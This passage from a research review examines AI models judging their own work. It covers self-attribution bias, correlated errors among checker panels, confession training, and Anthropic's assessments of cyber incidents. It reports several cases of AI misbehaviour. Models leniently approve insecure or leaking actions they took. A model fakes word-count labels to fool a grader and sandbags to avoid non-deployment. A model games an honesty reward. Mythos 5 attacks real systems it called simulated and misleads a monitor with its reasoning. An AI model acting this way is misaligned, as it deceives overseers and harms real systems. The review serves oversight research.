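This check resembles the swap of wrong answers, but it doesn't require the two programs to contain the same mistake. GPT-5 may have misread a problem when it wrote the program and misread it again as the judge, which would be a repeated misunderstanding rather than favoritism. A developer who relies on GPT-5 to check its own code would miss the errors either way.

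The effect was smaller on other tasks. On IFEval, whose criteria are simple instructions such as "use no commas", GPT-5 wrongly passed 7 of its own 32 failures, too few to support a conclusion. On medical conversations, it scored itself between four and five points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after allowing for its general leniency.

Some models favor other models' answers over their own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models choose between answers that two other models had scored as almost equal. Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. At the extremes, LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 31 points more often than the baseline, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 23 points less often. This method can't separate favoritism from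 taste, because a judge that prefers detailed answers and also writes them will favor its own even if it doesn't recognize them.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the influence of writing style by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 sentences. The models then rated their own and one another's choices, and seven gave their own higher average scores. This apparent self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges whose ratings varied little (at least 81% fell on two neighboring scores).

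### The same action in two places

All these experiments compare a judge's own text with different text. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, instead kept the text the same and changed where it appeared. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three formats:

- **New conversation:** the action appears in the user's message, and the model rates it.
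- **Previous turn:** the action appears as the model's own last reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

In one experiment, models wrote patches (small changes to a program) to fix real software problems. They then rated each patch from 0 to 10 for how likely it was to be correct, and the project's tests showed which patches worked.

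The researchers used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses at random scores 0.5.

| Where the patch appeared | AUROC |
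|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 |
| Same turn | 0.89 |

The judge ranked about 1 pair in 100 wrongly when it rated the patch in a new conversation, but about 11 in 100 when it did so in the same reply. The extra errors came mostly from higher ratings for patches that failed.

GPT-5 rates its own patches throughout this comparison, so only the format changes. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.99 for the previous-turn and same-turn formats when Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's patches. That judge didn't write the patches, but it is also a different model, so the result might instead reflect Claude Sonnet 4 being less sensitive to format.

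Other results in the paper avoid this problem by having each judge rate patches from several models. Moving a patch from a new conversation into the judge's own previous turn generally raised its rating most when the judge had written it. Patches by other models often gained little or nothing from the move. In coding, the bias seems to occur only when the patch is in the judge's previous turn and the judge wrote it. The pattern was less clear in scenarios with scam emails and fake security warnings, where ratings shifted even though the judge had not produced the actions.

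The effect also extended to safety. Khullar and colleagues planted code comments telling the model to write something insecure, and kept the patches in which it complied. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the patch was presented as its own work. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after it had apparently leaked the document itself. Reversals in the other direction were 5 to 10 times rarer.

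Tsui's Self-Correction Bench had already shown that models correct an error less often in their own text than in a user's when they aren't asked to review anything. Here the models were explicitly asked to rate the action, and many were still too lenient.

### Naming the author

Models' leniency toward their own work doesn't seem to come from knowing whose work they are rating. When Khullar and colleagues left an insecure patch in the user's message and changed only the stated author, a given model's ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named that model, another model or nobody.

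Chae and colleagues seem to contradict this. They labeled each set of story ingredients either "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labeled as their own, whoever had actually selected them. The average score was about 4.9 out of 7 for sets labeled as the judge's own and 4.5 for those labeled as another model's. Compared with ratings given without labels, scores could be higher for sets attributed to the judge and lower for sets attributed to another model.

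The two results are closer than they look, since 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range and half a point out of ten is 5%. A label may also matter more for a set of story ingredients, which has no correct score, than for a patch with a definite security hole. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reconsidered earlier verdicts labeled in the prompt as either its own or someone else's, and its accuracy differed by at most 0.8 points between the two labels.

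### Why the swap of wrong answers doesn't settle it

Roytburg and colleagues show that much of the earlier evidence on self-preference mostly reflects measurement error. But their control provides almost no evidence about self-attribution bias, so their work does not establish that models' leniency toward their own work is mostly measurement error overall.

Suppose a judge gives 3 out of 10 to both its own faulty patch and another model's equally faulty patch when each appears in a user's message. The swap of wrong answers would correctly show no self-preference. If the judge then gives its own patch a 6 when the patch appears in its previous reply, it has a self-attribution bias of three points. The swap can't detect this bias because it always puts both answers in the user's message.

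The explanation behind the control also doesn't fit. Roytburg and colleagues attribute most votes for a judge's own wrong answer to the difficulty of the question, but the difficulty doesn't change when the same judge rates the same patch twice. GPT-5 could also tell good patches from bad ones almost perfectly in a new conversation, so the patches weren't too hard for it to judge.

The cause of the bias is still unclear. Khullar and colleagues suspect some form of recognition, since the bias is usually strongest for text the model actually wrote. But the stated author makes little difference, so being told who wrote the text can't explain the bias by itself. They also compare it to commitment bias, people's tendency to defend a course of action because they chose it, but they haven't shown that a similar process occurs in models.

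They used short, simple tasks and did not study agents that work through many steps. By the end of 2026, there are much stronger models than the ones they tested, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

### Changing how the judge sees the work

The best-supported remedy for self-attribution bias is to copy the action, with whatever record is needed to understand it, into a new conversation and ask for the rating there. GPT-5 reached an AUROC of 0.99 in this format. This takes more computation than a follow-up question, because the model has to process the material again instead of reusing computation from the original conversation.

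Developers who use follow-up questions anyway should test them on actions the model has just produced. A test on other models' patches might show that blocking everything the monitor rates below 5 stops nearly all the faulty ones. But if the monitor rates its own faulty patches 6, the same rule lets them through, and the developers could not have learned this from the test.

Leaving the author out is better than naming a different one. Changing the stated author had little effect in the tests on code, and in the tests on story ingredients, labeling work as another model's lowered its scores regardless of quality.

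More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. A larger reasoning budget didn't consistently reduce Claude Sonnet 4's leniency toward its own insecure code. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning made GPT-5 slightly more accurate on IFEval but didn't lower its self-preference. After the swap of wrong answers, written reasoning raised Qwen2.5 14B's self-preference in mathematics from about zero to 18 points, although it reduced self-preference in some other cases.

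Other remedies target self-preference. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity) and took the majority. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in the four models they tested, all of which had strongly favored themselves. LongCat-Flash-Chat's fell by 70%, so the average reduction in the other three was less than a fifth. On IFEval, judges showed much less self-preference when they used rubrics than when they compared two answers directly. A majority vote among five judges from different developers cut the ratio for GPT-5's programs from about 20 to 4.

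A new conversation removes the cue that the work is the model's own but doesn't guarantee a strict review. GPT-5 was already being shown its programs as material to grade, not as its own earlier replies, when it marked so many of its failed tests as passed.

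## Shared errors between models that check one another

A new conversation can make a model stricter with its own work, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. In the pencil problem, even an impartial checker will approve the answer 37 if it also counts one pencil per pupil. A checker that treats Sydney as the capital of Australia will pass an essay with that mistake, whoever wrote it.

Shared errors are most likely when a model checks the work of a copy of itself, because both have the same knowledge and tend to make the same inferences. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested this with six small open models that read images and text. The models answered questions about medical images. Each then judged wrong answers from all six in a fresh conversation, without being told which model had written them. After allowing for how lenient each judge was and how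 convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it. When the models solved a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, the new answer matched the old error, or was compatible with it, 79% of the time. The models accepted far fewer wrong answers on general benchmarks, so medical images are an especially hard case.

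### The arithmetic of correlated misses

Suppose that two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. Their misses may instead be correlated. A correlation of 0 means that one checker's miss gives no information about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they miss exactly the same errors. For a miss rate *p* and a correlation ρ:

**share of errors that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)**

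If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 1% of errors. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses adds 4.5 percentage points, so both miss 5.5%. Once one checker has missed an error, the other misses it 55% of the time instead of 10%.

The benefit of adding more checkers depends on how misses overlap across the whole group, as well as on the correlation between pairs. The table shows the share of errors that every checker misses under three assumptions. In the last two columns, each checker still misses 10% of errors and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. The third column assumes that errors range smoothly from easy to hard to spot (a beta distribution). The fourth assumes that about 5.3% of errors are invisible to every checker, and that each checker independently misses 5% of the rest.

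| Checkers | Independent | Errors vary in difficulty | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| 10 | almost none | 1.3% | 5.3% |

When checkers share a blind spot, the third one adds almost nothing. Even in the more favorable case, the tenth checker has a 91% chance of missing an error that the first nine missed.

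Rejecting work whenever any checker objects also multiplies false alarms, so panels of models usually vote. Correlation makes the average of *n* votes less stable, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

**effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

The number of independent votes a panel is worth can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between its members' errors. At a correlation of 0.5, no panel is worth more than two votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to the judgments of nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.2 votes and limits any larger panel of the same kind to about 2.6. The formula describes how stable the vote is and doesn't predict its accuracy.

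### Judges favor models that make the same mistakes

Measuring how alike two models are requires some care, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA:

**similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, averaged over all questions and calculated from the probabilities they give each option. Chance agreement is what two independent models would reach. If they give the right option average probabilities of *a*₁ and *a*₂, and each question has *m* options, then:

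**chance agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (m − 1)**

For two models that are 90% accurate on ten-option questions, chance agreement is 81.1%. If they agree on 88% of the questions, their similarity is 0.36. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement, a distinction that simpler measures of shared error do not make.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects the accuracy of the models being judged, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the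 multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

The researchers compare this bias to recruiters' preference for applicants like themselves. A simpler explanation is that a judge without an answer key relies on its own answer, so it accepts any mistake it shares. In either case, keeping a judge from rating its own answers doesn't remove the bias.

They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets. If that trend continues, models will become less independent as checkers while people rely on them to catch errors that are harder for people to find.

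### The same wrong answer from different developers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim (not the Kim of the RCI paper), Garg and colleagues (2025) measured more directly how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the models agreed 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice.

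On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, where many models' architectures are secret, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. By the study's estimates, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. If both models are strong, choosing a checker from another company therefore helps less than one might hope.

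When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, the grading model overrated weaker models, especially those from its own developer. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

### What a correlation of 0.77 means for forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) reports an even higher correlation for predictions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, taken from the forecasting website Metaculus. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77.

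Some of the events dated back to 2019, so the models could have learned the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models were right and gave a probability above 95% or below 5%. This removed 27% of the questions, and on the remaining 414 the correlation was 0.78. The rule misses questions leaked to only one or two of the models, but leaks don't seem to explain the result.

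The error measure is a bigger problem, because scoring both models against the same outcome is enough to correlate their errors. If two forecasters each picked a probability at random between 20% and 80%, on questions where half the events happen, their errors would have a correlation of 0.89, because both would be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it didn't. The models' correlation of 0.77 therefore can't be used in the formula for joint misses. Spiro contrasts it with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, and a fair comparison would use the same measure on the same questions. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

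### Hard questions, tempting answers and faulty answer keys

Two models with little else in common can also err on the same questions because some questions are hard for everyone. Difficulty seems to explain only part of this overlap. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Kohli grouped items by how much human annotators disagreed about them, and this accounted for at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of nine independent judges. However, the items that people find ambiguous may not be the ones that are hard for models.

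A stronger objection to Kim and colleagues' baseline of 33% is that some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose the three wrong options attract 70%, 20% and 10% of mistaken answers. Two models that choose independently at those rates will agree on 54% of the questions they both get wrong, close to the 60% on Helm. Much of the agreement could therefore come from one wrong option being nearer the truth than the others. That would help explain the shared errors, but a checker that chooses the same wrong answer as the model it is checking would still miss the mistake.

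A faulty answer key can make models appear to share errors when they are in fact right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The judges were 92% accurate on average, their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. But if 5% of the labels were wrong, and each judge truly erred on 3% of pairs, independently of the others, the judges would also appear to be 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.59.

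A few wrong labels could produce the whole result, though this doesn't show that the labels were wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels, but on ten weaker judges with about 63% accuracy, where a few wrong labels make little difference. The same doubt applies to the finding that better models share more errors, because wrong labels make up a growing share of models' apparent mistakes as the models improve.

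*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated another grading model's most confident errors in 86.5% of their verdicts, compared with the 47.9% predicted from their general tendencies. For a second grading model, 72 of the confident errors were on items with several human raters, and the raters had disagreed about 62 of them. Disputed labels might therefore explain most of the repeats on those items, but not the repeats on items where the raters were unanimous.

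Most of this evidence also comes from tests with a fixed set of answers. When there are only two options, any two judges that are both wrong must have chosen the same one. Kim and colleagues did find shared deviations outside such tests. When models rated how well résumés fit jobs, their deviations from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 between models, but such ratings are partly a matter of opinion.

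### Mixed panels against repeated runs

Panels of different models get their best results on mathematics problems with free-form answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Ning Liu (2026) had four models from different developers each solve a problem once and took the most common answer. On the 2024 AIME, the panel solved 21 of 30 problems, while a vote among 32 answers from one model solved 13. Errors correlated at 0.68 between runs of one model, 0.52 between models of one family, and 0.47 between families. When Liu compared panels of equal size whose members were equally accurate, the mixed panels' advantage was 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points, so part of the 27-point gap on the AIME probably came from stronger members.

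The panel works on mathematics problems because its models tend to give different wrong answers. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer to an AIME problem, but they did on 3% of the graduate science questions in GPQA and 14% of a broad set of ten-option questions. The size of the gains is uncertain, however, because a setting such as a short output limit may have lowered the models' scores. Voting among one model's answers scored only 33% on GPQA, where guessing gives 25%.

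Liu's models solved problems without reading one another's work, whereas *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested checking with 37 models. Filtering answers through a checker raised accuracy most when the checker came from another model family and least when a model checked itself. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. The comparison may overstate the benefit of using a checker from another family, because a strong checker paired with other families also judges answers from many weaker models, whose errors are easier to spot. As in *Mind the Gap*, checking helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual recall.

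*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, November 2026) found no benefit from changing model families. The experiment tested models on 300 claims with fixed evidence. One run of a small Qwen model got 186 right, and a vote among five runs got 196. Letting a multi-role procedure built from the same model overrule the single run got 195, at a similar cost.

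In another version, a larger Qwen model proposed findings and an auditor decided which to accept. The researchers looked at claims that the larger Qwen model had got wrong on its own. When the procedure reached a verdict on these claims, it was wrong on 24 of 52 with a Qwen auditor and 32 of 59 with Google's Gemma as the auditor. The larger Qwen model's errors were more similar to Gemma's (0.78 on a scale corrected for accuracy) than to the smaller Qwen model's (0.52). The larger Qwen model and Gemma both often declined to give a verdict where the human annotators had given one, so they shared a strict standard as well as any misreadings.

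A panel of models can beat repeated runs of an average member and still lose to its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The table compares majority votes with the best single model in that study and in Kohli's.

| Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
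| Sentence inference, MNLI | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence inference, SNLI | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the better response | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Finding the best model takes labeled examples, which a vote doesn't need. But a unanimous vote is less reliable than it looks. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those.

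Adding weaker models to a panel increases its number of effectively independent votes but does not always make it more accurate. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, three strong judges were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes, and a panel of six strong and five weak judges was equivalent to 3.8. But the larger panel's vote was less accurate, at 91.5% against 93.3%. On a second dataset, about response safety, the larger panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

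### Making the check different

A checker can also differ from the author in what it looks for. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that one model judged proofs more accurately when run with twelve different prompts than when run twelve times with its best prompt. The different prompts targeted different aspects of a proof, so the votes were less correlated.

Jin and colleagues had a model turn the difference between its accepted answer and a rival answer into a narrow question about the image. The same model then answered that question in a new conversation without seeing either answer. This check revoked 24% of the wrong acceptances and 12% of the right ones. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes similar advantages for agents, which can compare several attempts and look up a source or redo a calculation where the attempts conflict. Comparison can't reveal a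 mistake that every attempt shares, so the design also includes a separate challenger for claims on which the attempts agree.

Outside evidence can help with that remaining case. *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel's members are likely to miss the same false claims and sends risky approvals to a checker that consults sources. The panel's agreement then determines which claims need outside evidence and no longer counts as evidence by itself.

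## 2025–2026: oversight that relies on a model's own judgment

Checking work with panels of models or outside evidence takes time and money, and an agent can take thousands of actions in a single run. Developers therefore also have models review their own work. In self-monitoring, an agent assesses its actions as it works, for example by rating how risky a command is before running it. In self-reporting, a model reports whether it broke any rules after finishing a task. Neither requires the model to fix anything, and an honest admission that an answer breaks a rule is useful to an overseer even if the model can't write a better answer.

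### Why ask the model that did the work

The model already has the record of its work in its context. An outside reviewer has to read that record from the beginning, and a long record can cover almost 2,000 actions. Asking the original model a follow-up question takes much less work.

The model may also have information that no outsider can see. Suppose an agent filling in a table can't find a sales figure and guesses. A reviewer who sees only the finished table can't tell the guess from a figure the agent looked up. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the model is better placed to report such things. When it reports on its answer, it has the same weights that produced the answer and can draw on the internal states it computed along the way, including reasoning it never put into words. They have not yet measured how much this access improves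 the reports.

Other experiments suggest that models can use at least some of this private information. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted "thoughts" directly into models' networks and found that the models could sometimes detect and describe them (Quanta Magazine, *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts*, 2026). *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt and Cywiński, 2026) studied Chinese models that give false answers on censored subjects. When asked to classify their own answers as true or false, these models did nearly as well as an uncensored model. A model that gives a false answer may therefore still contain the correct information, and a second question can sometimes elicit it.

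But the full context also contains everything the model has already committed to. Khullar and colleagues found that models judged their own actions more leniently in the conversation where they took those actions, which is also where they had the most information.

### Confessions with a reward of their own

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model little reason to admit misconduct. A single reward covers correctness, helpfulness, safety and style, and an admission can make an answer look worse. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way around this. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, to write a second output called a confession:

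1. The model answers a request and earns the usual reward for its answer.
2. A system message then calls for a report on that answer. The report lists every instruction the answer should have followed, including implied ones, and assesses whether it followed each of them. It also notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.
3. A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

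According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the model was asked for a confession a quarter of the time during training. If it cheats and then admits it, it keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and gets a further reward for the admission. A confession leaves the answer unchanged, unlike the critiques in Constitutional AI, which were used to revise it.

In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes in its chain of thought that exact counts are hard to guarantee, then puts "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its real length. OpenAI regards these labels as a trick to fool the grader. In its confession, the model marks the word-count requirement as not met and writes that the first sentence doesn't seem to have 12 words.

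A model could try to fool the judge of its confession too. Barak and colleagues expect honesty to win because it is usually easier. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling them. Cheating then earns more. When it comes to the confession, a false denial may also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge, but the model can easily show how it cheated, and the judge can easily check one specific claim. The condition is:

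**admitting pays if P(judge accepts a true admission) > P(judge accepts a false denial)**

The word-count task tested this by using a weak model that counted poorly to grade both the answers and the confessions. As training went on, the grader missed more of the wrong counts because the model being trained had learned to exploit its errors. But the confessions became more accurate, until they disclosed nearly all of the model's failures. A grader that often miscounts the words in a whole letter can still check the claim that one particular sentence is too short.

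The condition may not hold for misconduct that leaves little trace. If a judge would accept a denial 95% of the time, an admission earns hardly more than a denial, so the model has little incentive to be honest.

### What the confessions missed

On average across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those with nothing to confess. The share of misconduct that went unreported is:

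**share of violations missed = unreported violations / all violations**

The 4.4% figure would mean that the model failed to report about 9% of violations if half the answers broke an instruction, and 44% if only a tenth did.

OpenAI found that nearly all the misses came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. This is good news about the model's honesty, but it means confessions tend to fail where self-critique does, on errors the model doesn't recognize.

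In a later training run, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to list the misconduct as a failed requirement and less likely to say it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging (doing badly on purpose), in which the model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues describe most of these cases as borderline, but the missing motive matters more to an overseer than the wrong answers do.

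It is also unclear whether the training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it, and when the researchers analyzed its errors before and after training, they found no deliberate omissions. If the model wasn't lying in its reports before training, the improvement probably came from more thorough reports. A better test would start with a model that lies when asked to confess.

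Rewards for honesty can also encourage padding. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, partly because the model kept gaming an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. If a model reports every possible fault, the overseer can't tell which ones are real.

Barak and colleagues regard confessions as a complement to monitoring the model's chain of thought. In many of their early comparisons, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, although some of those tests looked for the influence of a hint or bias rather than misconduct. A confession also covers only the questions in its format, while a chain of thought can reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about. However, confessions worked even when the model had answered without any written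 reasoning.

### The same evidence inside and outside the run

During security exercises, four Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines three of the cases in depth. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository and got into a real company's database. In its chain of thought, the model generally described the internet as simulated.

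Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package in the real repository would be a real attack and would not be acceptable. Nobody had asked it to monitor itself. This self-assessment could have stopped it, but it then decided that the repository was probably simulated and continued.

To find out whether the model could have recognized its situation, Anthropic showed the output of each tool call (what a command or web request returned) to separate instances of Mythos 5. These instances saw one output at a time, without the earlier record, and labeled 79% of them as likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labeled only three outputs that way, about 1%. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

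The comparison isn't quite even, because the separate instances had to answer a direct question, while the 1% counts remarks the model happened to make. But if the figures cover the same outputs, silence can't explain most of the gap. The outputs the model didn't comment on and its three correct remarks account for at most 28 of the 79 points, so in at least 51% of cases the model treated an output as simulated when a separate instance judged it real.

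The gap was smaller in another incident, which involved an unreleased research model. While testing whether its internet access was real, the model interpreted 31% of the evidence as a sign that it was, compared with 66% for a separate instance.

Mythos 5 could therefore judge the evidence, but the context of the run biased how it used that ability. Its answers also changed as the run went on. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to publish the package, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. Within about 200 actions, the rate had fallen to 15%, and it later approached zero. It rose again after the second time a summary replaced part of the model's context, but not after the first, so the length of the record alone doesn't explain the pattern.

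The researchers also inserted a reminder to deal only with the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's continued activity overrides what it has just read.

Even better judgment didn't reliably change what the model did. At one key point, the researchers edited the record to make the signs that the internet was real more obvious. The share of replays in which the model noted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, the same as before. It abandoned its original plan only after an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

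The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar split between judgment and action after a separate incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the institute's 43 test runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though Mythos 5 stood out. Self-monitoring therefore needs a way to enforce the model's verdict, such as a program that blocks the action, because the model may give the right verdict and still go ahead.

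### Reasoning that misled a monitor

Anthropic also ran the records through an offline monitor, which reviews an agent's work afterward. It consisted of Claude Opus 4.8 with written instructions, followed by a second filter. The table shows what the monitor flagged when it had the agent's chain of thought and when it had only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results.

| Run | With the agent's reasoning | Without it |
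|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 1% of actions | About 50% of actions |
| Research model | Incident caught | Nothing flagged |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 50% of actions during the attack | Not reported |

In the Mythos 5 case, the monitor read the acting model's reasoning and concluded that the environment was simulated and the actions were therefore permitted. The monitor was a different model in a fresh context, but neither precaution helped while it could still read the acting model's justifications.

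The research model's run shows the opposite danger, that a monitor can miss an incident if it can't see the model's reasoning. That model eventually recognized the name of a real company, wrote that the company was outside the exercise, and stopped. The monitor caught the incident only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning, which was the only admission in the record.

An overseer could review each record both ways and investigate when either review raises an alarm. This would have caught both runs, but it costs about twice as much and produces more false alarms. The 50% figure comes from a harmful run, so it doesn't show how often the monitor would flag legitimate security work, which can involve the same commands.

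People had trusted the same reasoning. In July, Anthropic reported that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In the later assessment, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

### Few runs and borrowed actions

Anthropic's percentages cover many questions but very few runs, since the in-depth analysis used one record from each of three models. Language models classified most of the reasoning and answers, and the researchers could not check all the labels by hand. The researchers trust comparisons between conditions more than any single rate. The 1% figure is especially uncertain. Three cases are 1% of about 270 outputs, but the run had 1,881 actions, so the figure seems to cover only part of the run. Anthropic was also investigating its own models, though it has signed an agreement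 for the evaluator METR to conduct an independent investigation.

Newer models acknowledged biased reasoning in the same records more often. When asked right after a harmful step whether the reasoning was biased, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 said yes nearly every time, while Mythos 5 did so only about 23% of the time for its own run. But the newer models were judging actions they hadn't taken, and self-attribution bias would make them more candid about another model's actions than about their own. Self-attribution bias can't explain the whole difference, because Mythos 5 said yes only about 37% of the time for the research model's run.

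In new simulated exercises, where the models chose their own actions, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run by the two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the model had stated that its environment was simulated. The models were right this time, so these exercises can't show whether they would recognize a real system.

### Three causes of failure and their remedies

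A model may approve its own bad work because it can't detect the error, because having produced the work biases its judgment, or because it has a reason to conceal an error it has detected. The overseer sees the same false approval in each case, but each cause needs a different remedy.

| Remedy | Can't see the error | Biased by having acted | Has a reason to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh context | Little help | Good first step | Fails if a fresh copy has the same reason |
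| Withholding the author's reasoning | Helps if the reasoning makes the error look plausible | Removes the excuses | Removes the excuses, but also any admission |
| A different model | Helps if it makes different errors | Helps if it doesn't rely on the excuses | Helps if it doesn't share the reason |
| Outside evidence | Most reliable | Helps if an uncommitted checker weighs it | Most reliable if the model can't alter it |

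Repeating the check in a fresh context is also an easy way to investigate why a model missed an error. If the model catches the error there, it was able to detect it. If it misses the error again, it may lack the knowledge or may be hiding what it knows, and asking the same model a third time is unlikely to show which.

Most of the missed confessions involve errors the model can't detect. A more honest model would still miss these errors, and so would a fresh copy of the same model. A different model may catch them, but models from different developers share many errors. Outside evidence is more dependable. When Anthropic searched about 481 million records for further incidents, it first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which don't depend on what a model believed about its situation. This left 9.2 million records for Claude to review.

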